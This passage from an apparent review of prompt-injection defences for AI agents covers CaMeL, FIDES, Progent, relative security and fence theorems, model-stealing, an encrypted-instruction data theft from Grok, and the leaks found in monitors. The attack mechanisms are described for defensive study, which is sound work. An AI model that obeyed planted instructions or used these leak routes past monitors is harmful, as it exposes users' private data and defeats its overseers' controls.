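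The guarantee covers only very small changes to each pixel when the change is spread over the whole image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so a distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.4 of a brightness step, far less than the 8 steps that attack studies commonly allowed. Testers also have to estimate *p* from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99.7%, which corresponds to an *R* of about 1.4.

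Distance-based guarantees work poorly for language. They cover small changes to an original input, but a hostile email does not have to resemble any original. Counting changed words would provide a distance, but "do not forward this file" is one word away from its opposite, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. A certificate also guarantees only that the system's choice from a fixed list of answers will stay the same. An assistant can word a good reply in countless ways, and the harm often comes from an action it takes.

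### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Designers of out-of-band defences assume that an attacker can fool the model, so they use a fixed program outside it to limit what happens next. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the cure for SQL injection. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database command before inserting the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile text. The database could then no longer interpret the text as part of the command. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so for AI tools the separation has to happen outside the model.

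The fixed program is usually a *reference monitor*, an idea from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify completely. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) points out that a written instruction to the model meets none of these requirements, since later text can override it or the model may overlook it. With a monitor, the email assistant's model can only propose an action, such as sending a file to an address. The monitor checks the proposal against its rules and allows or refuses it.

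The simplest rules apply *least privilege*, which means giving each task only the permissions it needs. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant doesn't need to send anything, so the monitor can block all sending until the task is over. A planted instruction to forward the inbox then fails, even if the assistant tries to follow it.

Least privilege does not help much when the task needs the permission an attacker wants to misuse. If the user wants a summary emailed to a manager, the monitor has to distinguish that email from one the attacker wants sent. *Information-flow labels* help it do so. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses an *integrity* label, which records whether data came from a trusted source, and a *confidentiality* label, which records who may read it. The labels on any output depend on the labels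 of the data used to produce it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if any of the text used to produce it was untrusted.

The monitor can then allow a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it, and allow data to be sent only to people permitted to read it. With the second rule alone, prompt injection could still succeed, but the assistant could send private data only to people already permitted to read it.

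### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind combined these ideas in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system with the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an outsider may have edited.

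1. *Trusted plan.* A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
2. *Quarantined reading.* A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and address. CaMeL stores them in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. *Labelled values.* The interpreter, the program that runs the plan, attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the value inherits them.
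4. *Checks before actions.* Before each tool call, a fixed policy examines the tags. If the recipient is a known, trusted address, the email goes out. If not, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

Willison proposed the split between a planning model and a quarantined one in 2023. The split stops planted text from adding a step to the plan, but CaMeL's developers noticed that the text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run as written and send the document to the attacker. The tags close this gap by recording that the address came from the notes.

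CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The drop in tasks solved is an average and can be much larger for some kinds of work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see many approval requests may start to approve them without reading.

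CaMeL's developers reported ways to leak data past its checks, summarised in *PolicySniff* (2026). If a plan contacts an outside server only when some private fact is true, whoever runs the server can infer the fact. If an error that depends on private data stops a plan before a visible step, the missing step reveals the data. A program with access to a clock could also leak information through the time a step takes. In CaMeL's strict mode, tags also follow the conditions that decide which steps run, which blocks the developers' examples involving conditions and errors. The timing example does not work in CaMeL because its interpreter has no clock.

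Garby and colleagues found further leaks in CaMeL. CaMeL blocks a plan that checks whether a bank balance is high and, if so, emails an outsider. But a plan can set a variable to "rich" at the start and change it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never tags the variable as private, and a later step can send an email that depends on it. Another leak comes from the loop that reruns the interpreter after a failed attempt. Whether a policy check blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An outsider cannot easily write such plans, because the planning model never reads the outsider's text. But the leaks show that careful design is not a substitute for a proof, which CaMeL lacked.

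### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses labels but lets the planning model choose its next step after each result. It replaces untrusted results with variable names, so the model can pass an email along without reading it. If the next step depends on what the email says, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no leaves an attacker little room to plant instructions.

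When Costa and colleagues ran a fixed AgentDojo attack on agents using GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted tasks, while FIDES with its policy checks on carried out none. The labels made this result easier to achieve, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company would have to choose its labels without a list of the attacks. Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, FIDES completed only 50% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the same agent with policy checks but without FIDES's variables. The gap was smaller with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

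*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to an existing agent through rules about which tools it may call and with what arguments, such as permission to send Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks each change and can determine exactly whether the new rules permit more than the old ones. It applies changes that only remove permissions and holds those that add permissions until somebody approves them. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions cannot expand without approval. On AgentDojo, the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

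The proof does not show that the initial rules were sensible or that the approver was paying attention. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also notes that Progent controls only tool calls, so its guarantee does not cover attacks that change what the assistant tells the user.

### Noninterference and its price

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the classic definition of a system that leaks nothing in 1982. A system has *noninterference* if

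> for any two sets of private data, and any input from the attacker, the attacker observes the same thing.

If changing the user's files never changes anything the attacker sees, the attacker cannot learn about the files. This condition rules out indirect leaks as well as copied text. An assistant that books an appointment with a cancer specialist because of a medical letter violates it if the attacker can see the booking, even if the assistant never quotes the letter.

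A useful assistant usually has to fail this test. For example, if it answers meeting requests with the user's free times, its replies depend on a private calendar, and anyone may send a request. A company could write an exception for the calendar, but it would also need one for every other task that involves sharing private information.

Costa and colleagues judged that full noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data. They prove that FIDES satisfies a weaker property, *explicit secrecy*, which prevents forbidden direct flows of data but doesn't stop an observer from inferring private data from the agent's actions. The assistant that books the specialist could satisfy explicit secrecy even if the booking allowed such an inference.

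Garby and colleagues keep noninterference but apply it to labels. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value, including the conversation with the model, has a label. They prove that inputs with a given label can affect only results whose labels allow it. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. A program can mark untrusted data as trusted, but only in an explicit step that an auditor can find, and this step does not weaken the protection of secrets.

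The theorem allows one kind of leak, in which private data affects whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues put a limit on this leak. For example, if the agent fails to finish in 2% of runs with each of two secrets, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most two percentage points between them.

Garby and colleagues also narrow the gap between the proof and the program that runs, which is where CaMeL's retry loop leaked. They wrote their interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and this interpreter itself calls the model and runs the agent. In AgentDojo's banking setting, an agent running on it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. A noninterference theorem does not rule out such attacks, because an attacker may still reach a goal through actions that the labels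 permit.

### Relative security

In November 2026, Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposed a way to permit useful disclosures without listing them. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is *relatively secure* if

If some input lets an attacker tell two sets of private data apart through the real agent, some input would also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent.

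Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker emails the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the assistant obeys. This doesn't violate relative security, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. Now suppose the assistant also holds a password reset code, and a planted instruction makes it add the code to its reply. This violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

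The definition can be too permissive. For example, a reference agent might let an attacker guess a six-digit code and answer only "right" or "wrong", while a planted instruction makes the real agent send the whole code. The definition accepts the real agent because the attacker could have distinguished any two codes by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Yet the real agent reveals in one message what might otherwise take nearly a million guesses. Dongol therefore adds a *uniform* version, which rejects this agent by requiring that the input to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

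Relative security also doesn't protect against a plan that itself leaks data. If the plan sends Alice's medical records to a stranger, the reference agent does the same, so the comparison reveals no violation. Someone has to check separately what the plan discloses. Dongol proves that if the reference agent reveals at most the calendar, so does any relatively secure agent with the same plan. The person checking the plan can therefore ignore prompt injection.

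### The fence theorem

A *fence* is a rule in the monitor that withdraws certain tools once the agent reads untrusted content. Suppose Alice's assistant looks up her account number, then reads an email containing an instruction to open a web address that includes the number. If the monitor withdraws web access when the assistant reads the email, the model can still try to open the address, but the monitor blocks the attempt.

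Dongol's fence theorem generalises this example. If the monitor withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted reading, and never gives those tools back, then the agent is relatively secure. This holds for every plan and for every way the model might interpret the planted text, under three further conditions:

- each planted instruction leads to a single tool call;
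- the moments at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers;
- the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the model obeys a planted instruction, the monitor silently refuses the call, and the plan continues from where it left off. Removing the refused calls leaves a run of the reference agent with the same visible messages, so the attacker learns nothing extra. The same argument proves the stricter uniform version. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model cannot obey planted instructions forever without returning to the plan.

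The timing of the fence matters, as three of Dongol's examples show. In each, the plan itself tells the monitor when to block sending.

| Example | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read email, read secret, block sending | The email can make the agent send the secret before the block |
| Middle fence | Read email, block sending, read secret | The new secret is safe, but the email can make the agent send private data already in its memory |
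| Early fence | Block sending, then read email | Secure against every single-call instruction |

The middle fence is an easy mistake because it protects the secret the designer had in mind, but an assistant with notes from earlier conversations has other secrets in memory from the start.

An assistant that must reply to an email after reading it cannot do so if the monitor has blocked sending. Relative security does not measure this loss because the reference agent loses the same ability, so even a monitor that refuses everything would meet the definition.

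An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that the monitor can safely return them at the start of a fresh session, when the earlier email is no longer in the model's context. Saved memory can undo this protection. In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which was loaded into every later conversation. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence fails if it treats the memory as part of a fresh session but succeeds if it treats the memory as untrusted content.

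### Twenty-five agents, proved or refuted

Dongol judges 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the security of the other six depends on what the attacker can see or how the model behaves. Eight of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example, although the fence theorems extend two of these eight to whole classes of attack. For instance, an agent that may open only one newsletter's web address is secure against the two emails that Dongol tried. But a different email could tell the agent to open that address if a secret is 0 and a forbidden address otherwise. An attacker who saw whether the newsletter request went out would then learn the secret.

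If a user approves "sending one email", a planted instruction can cause the system to send a different email first and use up the approval. If the user approves the exact text, only that text can be sent, although an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether some private value is identical to it. Marking outside text so that the model will distrust it, as Spotlighting does, offers no guarantee, because a model could treat marked text exactly as another model treats unmarked text.

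Two examples use tags like those in CaMeL's normal mode. In one, the assistant drafts a reply from private notes and an outsider's email. The agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but only because the monitor refuses every reply, including harmless ones. In the other, the plan sends the outsider either a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both messages pass the check, but a planted instruction can make the choice depend on the notes. Dongol did not model CaMeL's strict mode, which its developers designed to prevent this kind of leak.

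The theory and all the examples fill about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dongol produced the proofs with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code. Because Isabelle checked them all, the main remaining doubt is whether the definitions fit a given product.

### What the proofs leave out

Dongol's theorems concern leaks. A planted instruction can make the assistant delete the user's mail or accept an unwanted meeting without revealing a secret to anyone, so an agent can satisfy relative security and still follow the attacker's instructions. A fence around the delete function would prevent the deletion, but checking for relative security would not show that the fence was needed. FIDES's rule about consequential actions and Progent's permissions address such hijacking more directly.

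The proofs also cover only what their definitions let the attacker observe. *PolicySniff* studies leaks through a graphics processor that several programs share. Neither a list of permitted tool calls nor a fence would prevent these leaks. Dongol assumes that showing the user a reply has no effect that an attacker can see, and notes that loading an image would break this assumption. EchoLeak got data out of Copilot by loading an image, so a fence around Copilot's email function would not have stopped it. The theorems also do not cover a search engine that the attacker controls, because it receives the agent's query and can base its answer on it.

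Wrong labels invalidate a proof without causing any visible error. For example, a user's calendar should not be labelled as trusted if strangers can add invitations to it. Most of these systems also trust the user's requests, even though users may paste hostile text into them. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the system would then refuse more legitimate work.

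Sometimes only a fallible detector can supply the label, for example when the monitor needs to know whether a message concerns a confidential project. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how to limit the overall risk. Suppose a detector gives one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another 25%. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would pass both, but the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. Their method calculates a safe upper limit on this chance without assuming independence, but it assumes that attackers cannot change how often the detector fails. That assumption may be reasonable for documents that employees wrote, but adaptive attackers have repeatedly fooled filters that read the attackers' own text.

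Dongol's framework assumes the planner's output is correct, so it gives no protection if the planning model misinterprets the request and sends a file to the wrong Bob. It also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Many coding and browser agents work this way because their next step depends on what they read in a file or a page. The guarantees for FIDES and the LLMbda calculus do cover such agents, but depend on the labels and the policies that use them.

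Most of these guarantees also allow an attacker to influence what the assistant writes to its own user. A planted sentence could make an email summary omit an important warning, and the user might act on the summary. Shkolnikov therefore treats unauthorised actions and manipulated answers as separate problems. In his system, a fixed monitor provably prevents untrusted text from authorising an action, while a series of prompts tries to remove planted instructions before the model writes its answer. He can measure how well the prompts work but cannot prove it. They raised the share of attacks the system withstood from 27% to 94%, and the figure was 87% under adaptive red-teaming.

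## How do experiments and proofs correct each other?

Many AI products combine parts that researchers can prove things about with parts they can only test. A proof may describe the product wrongly, and a test may omit an important attack. Researchers can use each method to find mistakes in the other, and sometimes one makes the other possible.

### Working out a model's hidden size

In early 2024, companies kept the sizes of their leading models secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used algebra to work out one of these sizes from the models' outputs.

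Before it chooses the next token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*; the LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an *h* between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose a model has four tokens and an *h* of 2. For a hidden vector (*a*, *b*), its matrix gives the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*.

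| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third list equals the first plus twice the second. Every later list will also be a combination of the first two, because all the lists come from two hidden numbers. The outsider can therefore conclude that *h* is 2.

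For real models, the proof shows that the number of independent lists can never exceed *h*, and that it equals *h* if the prompts' hidden vectors vary in all *h* dimensions and the matrix does not collapse any of them. Computers round their results, so real lists are never exact combinations of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the lists varied in each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with an *h* of 2,048, the number of significant directions grew with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048, then stopped.

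The method came within one dimension of the documented size on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 dimensions instead of 768, and closer inspection showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The experiment thus showed that GPT-2 Small does not meet the condition in the second part of the proof, although the first part still holds.

Companies did not show customers complete lists of scores, but some showed probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full lists. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models. They found sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Finding the sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and the researchers withheld those sizes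 at OpenAI's request. They also recovered the whole final matrix of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, except for a change of coordinates that, as they proved, cannot be determined from the scores.

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. Black-box research rarely gets such strong confirmation, because outsiders usually can't check their results against the true answer. Researchers would have had little reason to collect thousands of score lists without the algebra, and they needed the experiment to learn whether rounding and the restricted interface hid the pattern.

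OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested stopping customers from using both features in the same query, since the attack costs about ten times as much when they can't be combined. They also suggested adding fake dimensions to the final layer, and used this method to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. An outsider who measured a model disguised this way would get its size wrong even though the algebra was correct.

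The final layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm from stealing it and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. But the experiment raised a new theoretical question, whether someone could efficiently steal an entire model of a simpler kind. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) cites the experiment and studies this question, starting with hidden Markov models, an early type of language model.

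### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Ball and colleagues proved that some models can read hidden instructions that no sufficiently fast filter can detect. In August 2026, the security firm Adversa AI described a similar attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, in *Zero-click Grok data theft*.

A user asks Grok to summarise a web page. The page contains encrypted instructions and everything needed to decrypt them. Grok decrypts the instructions by running a program in its own workspace, then follows them. It sends the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. The user doesn't click on anything or see a warning.

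Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked on August 19. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reports that Grok was still leaking data. A related jailbreak of Google's Gemini worked much less often by August than in June. Adversa AI had not reported this jailbreak to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. It could not tell whether new filters or a new model explained the improvement.

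In the attack, as in the argument by Ball and colleagues, the harmful instruction becomes readable only when the system behind the filter does some computing that the filter does not do.

However, the filter fails for different reasons in the theorem and in the attack. In the theorem, it does not have enough time to open the lock. On the attacker's web page, the key was next to the encrypted text, so a filter that ran the decryption could have read the instructions. According to Adversa AI, such filters examine text without running any code. A company can change that design choice.

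The attack was also much less well hidden than the theorem's prompts, which look like ordinary requests. The page contained a block of encrypted text with directions for decrypting it. A filter could flag that combination, but it would also flag some legitimate pages. Adversa AI recommends treating the combination only as a reason for closer review.

In another respect, the attack makes the theorem seem more relevant to real products. The proof assumes a model that someone has altered to contain a decoder. Nobody had to alter Grok, because it could run code and followed the page's directions. An attacker has to explain the decoding openly, but in this case the explanation did not reveal the attack.

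Theory directly influenced the earlier cipher attack on Grok and other products. Jaiden Fairoze, who led that work, told Quanta Magazine that his team used no real cryptography and was "just" inspired by it. Adversa AI compares its own attack with earlier work on ciphers but does not mention the theorem, so the attack's resemblance to the theorem may be a coincidence.

The theorem is still useful for choosing a repair. xAI could stop the published attack by making its filter decrypt suspicious text, but an attacker could then use encryption that takes longer to undo than the filter is allowed to run, the case Ball and colleagues analyse. A better repair would be to limit Grok's actions, for example by preventing it from sending private data to an address that came from a web page. Adversa AI similarly recommends asking the user to confirm any new destination.

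The published evidence shows that the attack worked, but not how often or exactly why. Adversa AI argues that strong encryption matters because the model has to run a program to remove it, and then treats the program's output as more trustworthy than text from a web page. To test this, researchers could put the same instructions on three pages, one in plain text, one in a simple code and one encrypted, and compare the success rates. Adversa AI reports no such comparison. It also sells a product that it says blocks the attack, so an independent test would be valuable.

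### An adaptive test of Progent

The proof for Progent does not cover an attacker who uses deception to get looser rules approved. Narisetty and colleagues tested a version of Progent in which the language model that writes the rules could also loosen them during a task, and they attacked that model.

They ran the test on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. The *standard* attack was AgentDojo's bundled template. The *adaptive* attack was a planted text, written by hand, that presented the harmful action as a necessary and already authorised step. They took eight user tasks from each of three settings, paired each with every planted task, and repeated the whole test three times. The table shows the average percentage of these pairs in which the attacker succeeded.

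| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is much harder to interpret, because an attack designed to beat a defence should not do worse than one that ignores it. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the reassuring wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. They did not run the adaptive attack without Progent, so the results don't show whether Progent stopped it or the agent would have ignored it anyway. An attacker who picked the better of the two attacks in each setting would have succeeded in 4.8% of cases on average.

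The attack failed in the office setting even without a defence, so the zeros there are no evidence about whether Progent works. In the run the researchers examined, the model read an instruction planted in a calendar entry but just answered the user's question. Excluding the office setting, the three means are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

The three runs gave similar results, but all used the same tasks and model, so they don't show that the result would hold for other tasks or a stronger agent. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge these limits and did not try an attack optimised by a program. They work for LaunchSafe, a firm that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had some interest in a favourable result.

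Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the agent completed fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that out-of-band defences still lack the independent adaptive testing that exposed the weaknesses of filters and training. Progent's developers had attacked their own rule-writing model, succeeding about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, and another team had tried Progent and CaMeL on more varied tasks. But nobody had tested the whole class of defences against the same set of strong attacks. Narisetty and colleagues propose tests that forge the labels on data, trick users into approving actions, or look for indirect leaks.

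They also want to test attacks that use only actions the rules already permit. For example, a rule that allows messages only to Alice would not stop a planted instruction to send her a phishing link. This seems to be the most important gap, because an attacker who stays within the rules does not have to fool the monitor.

The argument for testing with adaptive attacks applies even to defences with proofs. If a proof is correct, no attack within its assumptions will break the guarantee, so testing the guarantee itself is unnecessary. But adaptive attackers can look for wrong labels, careless approvals and differences between the proof and the software.

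### Turning a refutation into a test

In work on relative security, Dongol compares a real agent with a reference agent that never obeys planted text. To prove that an agent is *not* relatively secure, Dongol describes two runs in which the attacker sends the same input, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker observes different results, then proves that the reference agent would not let the attacker distinguish those two secrets. Dongol points out that each such proof gives testers a concrete experiment.

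Take the email that tells an assistant to open a web address containing the user's account number. A tester can create two test accounts that are identical except for the account number, send both the same email, and ask each assistant for a summary. If the assistants' outgoing web requests contain the two different numbers, the assistants have leaked them.

Comparing a system's outputs under two different secrets can reveal leaks that a search for one secret would miss. In Dongol's example, an assistant sends 1 or 0 depending on private notes but never sends any text from them. Searching its messages for that text would find nothing, but changing the notes and keeping everything else the same might change the number it sends.

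Because language models are partly random, the tester should run each version many times. Suppose the assistant sends a 1 in 18 of 20 runs with one set of notes and in 3 of 20 with the other. Chance would almost never produce such a large difference. Running both test accounts with the same notes provides a control, since any consistent difference between them must then come from something other than the notes.

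Refutations can also suggest attacks that a tester might not think of. In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant reads a private report each day and then reads an email. The monitor blocks sending after the assistant reads the email, but lifts the block when it reads the next report, while the old email is still in the model's context. A hostile email on Monday can therefore make the assistant send out Tuesday's report. A test that ended after one email would miss this leak.

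If the test finds a leak, it confirms a vulnerability in the product. If it finds none, the product may still be insecure, or the refutation may rely on behaviour that this model does not show. For example, Dongol's refutation of Spotlighting does not show that any real model obeys marked text, but the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed that several did.

Failing to find a proof of security is much weaker evidence of insecurity than a refutation is. Dongol showed that the standard proof method cannot prove the assistant that shares Alice's calendar secure. The method requires the runs of the real agent and the reference agent to stay in step, but planted text makes the real agent send the calendar earlier than the reference agent would. Dongol then used a new method to prove that the agent was relatively secure against this attack.

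### When the product differs from the formal model

A correct proof can give false confidence if the product does something that the formal model leaves out. Dongol lists seven conditions that a product must meet for the theorems to apply, and a tester can look for violations of each:

- *A trusted program runs the plan.* Check whether planted text can make the agent skip or change a step.
- *Every action and every reading of outside text goes through the monitor.* Look for a browser or other tool with its own connection to the internet.
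- *Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed it.* Check whether the product loads a page first and asks permission afterwards.
- *Attackers cannot see when the monitor refuses something.* Look for differences in error messages, public logs and usage limits.
- *Attackers cannot see the agent's internal steps.* Check whether showing the user an answer contacts an outside server, for example to load an image.
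- *A new session clears everything the model kept from outside text.* Look for saved memories and documents that the product retrieves automatically.
- *Attackers cannot write to trusted sources.* Try sending a calendar invitation from an unknown account.

In the SpAIware attack, ChatGPT's long-term memory violated the condition about new sessions. In Dongol's formal version, starting a session still clears the model's context as the definition requires, so someone who checked only that step would have found nothing wrong.

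Simplifying a task can also make a defence look more practical than it is. Dongol formally models a reported attack in which a stranger's message in a public software project made a coding agent publish private data as a proposed code change. In the model, the user only wants a summary of the messages, so a monitor can block all proposed changes without affecting the task. In the reported case, the agent was supposed to handle the messages, which might require proposing a change. The same monitor would protect the data but could stop the agent from doing its job.

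Predictions about an attack's efficiency need testing too. Carlini and colleagues designed one method to recover four token scores per query and a more sophisticated method to recover five. The second method should have needed fewer queries, but in practice it needed 0.64 per score, compared with 0.25 for the first. It also recovered only half as many bits of precision, because its calculations were more sensitive to small errors.

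The table compares what researchers can learn from each kind of work.

| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | This version of the product fails under the tested conditions | The judge is right, and the attacker had only the access that the threat model allows | A vendor blocks one version of the attack and believes the underlying weakness is gone |
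| Series of failed attacks | An upper limit on how often these attackers succeed at these tasks | The attacks would have worked without the defence, and the tasks resemble real use | A weak attack makes the defence look strong |
| Measurement based on theory | The value of something hidden, such as a layer's size | The product has the structure that the theory describes | The vendor has disguised the structure, or the model does not use all of it |
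| Security proof | No attacker in a stated class can cause a stated kind of harm | The running product matches the formal model, including its labels, memory and visible side effects | The product leaks through a feature that the formal model omits |
| Impossibility proof | No defence of a stated kind can protect every model | Certain cryptographic problems are hard, and someone can build the model used in the proof | Readers apply the result to every product, or dismiss it because the model is artificial |
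| Refutation in a formal model | Some possible behaviour of the model would break the guarantee | The model may behave in the worst way the definitions allow | The real model does not behave that way, or another part of the product blocks the attack |

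## What evidence is enough to call an AI system secure?

People who agree on every test result and theorem about an AI product can still disagree about whether it is secure. Some want a proof, others want a long record of failed attacks, and others would accept a known weakness if attackers would have to spend more to exploit it than they would gain, or if the damage would be small.

### Competing standards

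Researchers such as Dongol and Garby treat security as a theorem to be proved about a precisely described system. This is the only standard that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the theorem rules out only the harms included in its definition of security, and it applies to the product on sale only if that product matches the description.

Cryptographers mostly trust a cipher because it has survived attack. The US government chose the AES cipher, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, through a public competition that ended in 2000. Anyone can study the design, and specialists have found no practical way to break it. Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues want AI researchers to open their defences to attack in a similar way. This standard suits a cipher unusually well because the cipher never changes, so 26 years of failed attacks are evidence about the version in use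 today. But a vendor may replace an AI assistant's model every few months, and most of the past attacks will then have been on models it no longer uses. A system may also have a clean record only because no skilled attacker has tried to break it.

Under a standard based on cost, a product is secure if an attack would cost more than the attacker could expect to gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues hold a version of this view, and NIST's reasoning about deterring attackers comes close to it. A vendor can estimate the cost by testing but has to guess the gain, which varies widely between attackers. The cost can also fall sharply as soon as someone publishes a working attack.

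Risk managers ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as eliminating risks or reducing them to an acceptable level. This standard lets a company use an imperfect tool where mistakes do little harm. But somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and a vendor that decides alone may accept a risk that falls on its customers, or choose the acceptable level after seeing the results.

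An email assistant may need all of these standards at once. The evidence might be a proof for its sending function, a history of attacks for its filter, and a judgement about cost or residual risk for everything else. Safety engineers have a method for combining such different kinds of evidence.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Google DeepMind plans to use safety cases to address misuse of its models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a case arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability from one arguing that safeguards keep people from misusing an ability it has,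 and only the second kind depends on resistance to attack.

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that an assistant's filter stops planted instructions, and the evidence is that 500 hostile emails failed. The argument would have to add that the attackers knew how the filter worked and that their emails succeeded with it switched off. Writing these statements down lets critics challenge them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that some AI safety cases omit this argument. One published template links evidence to a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

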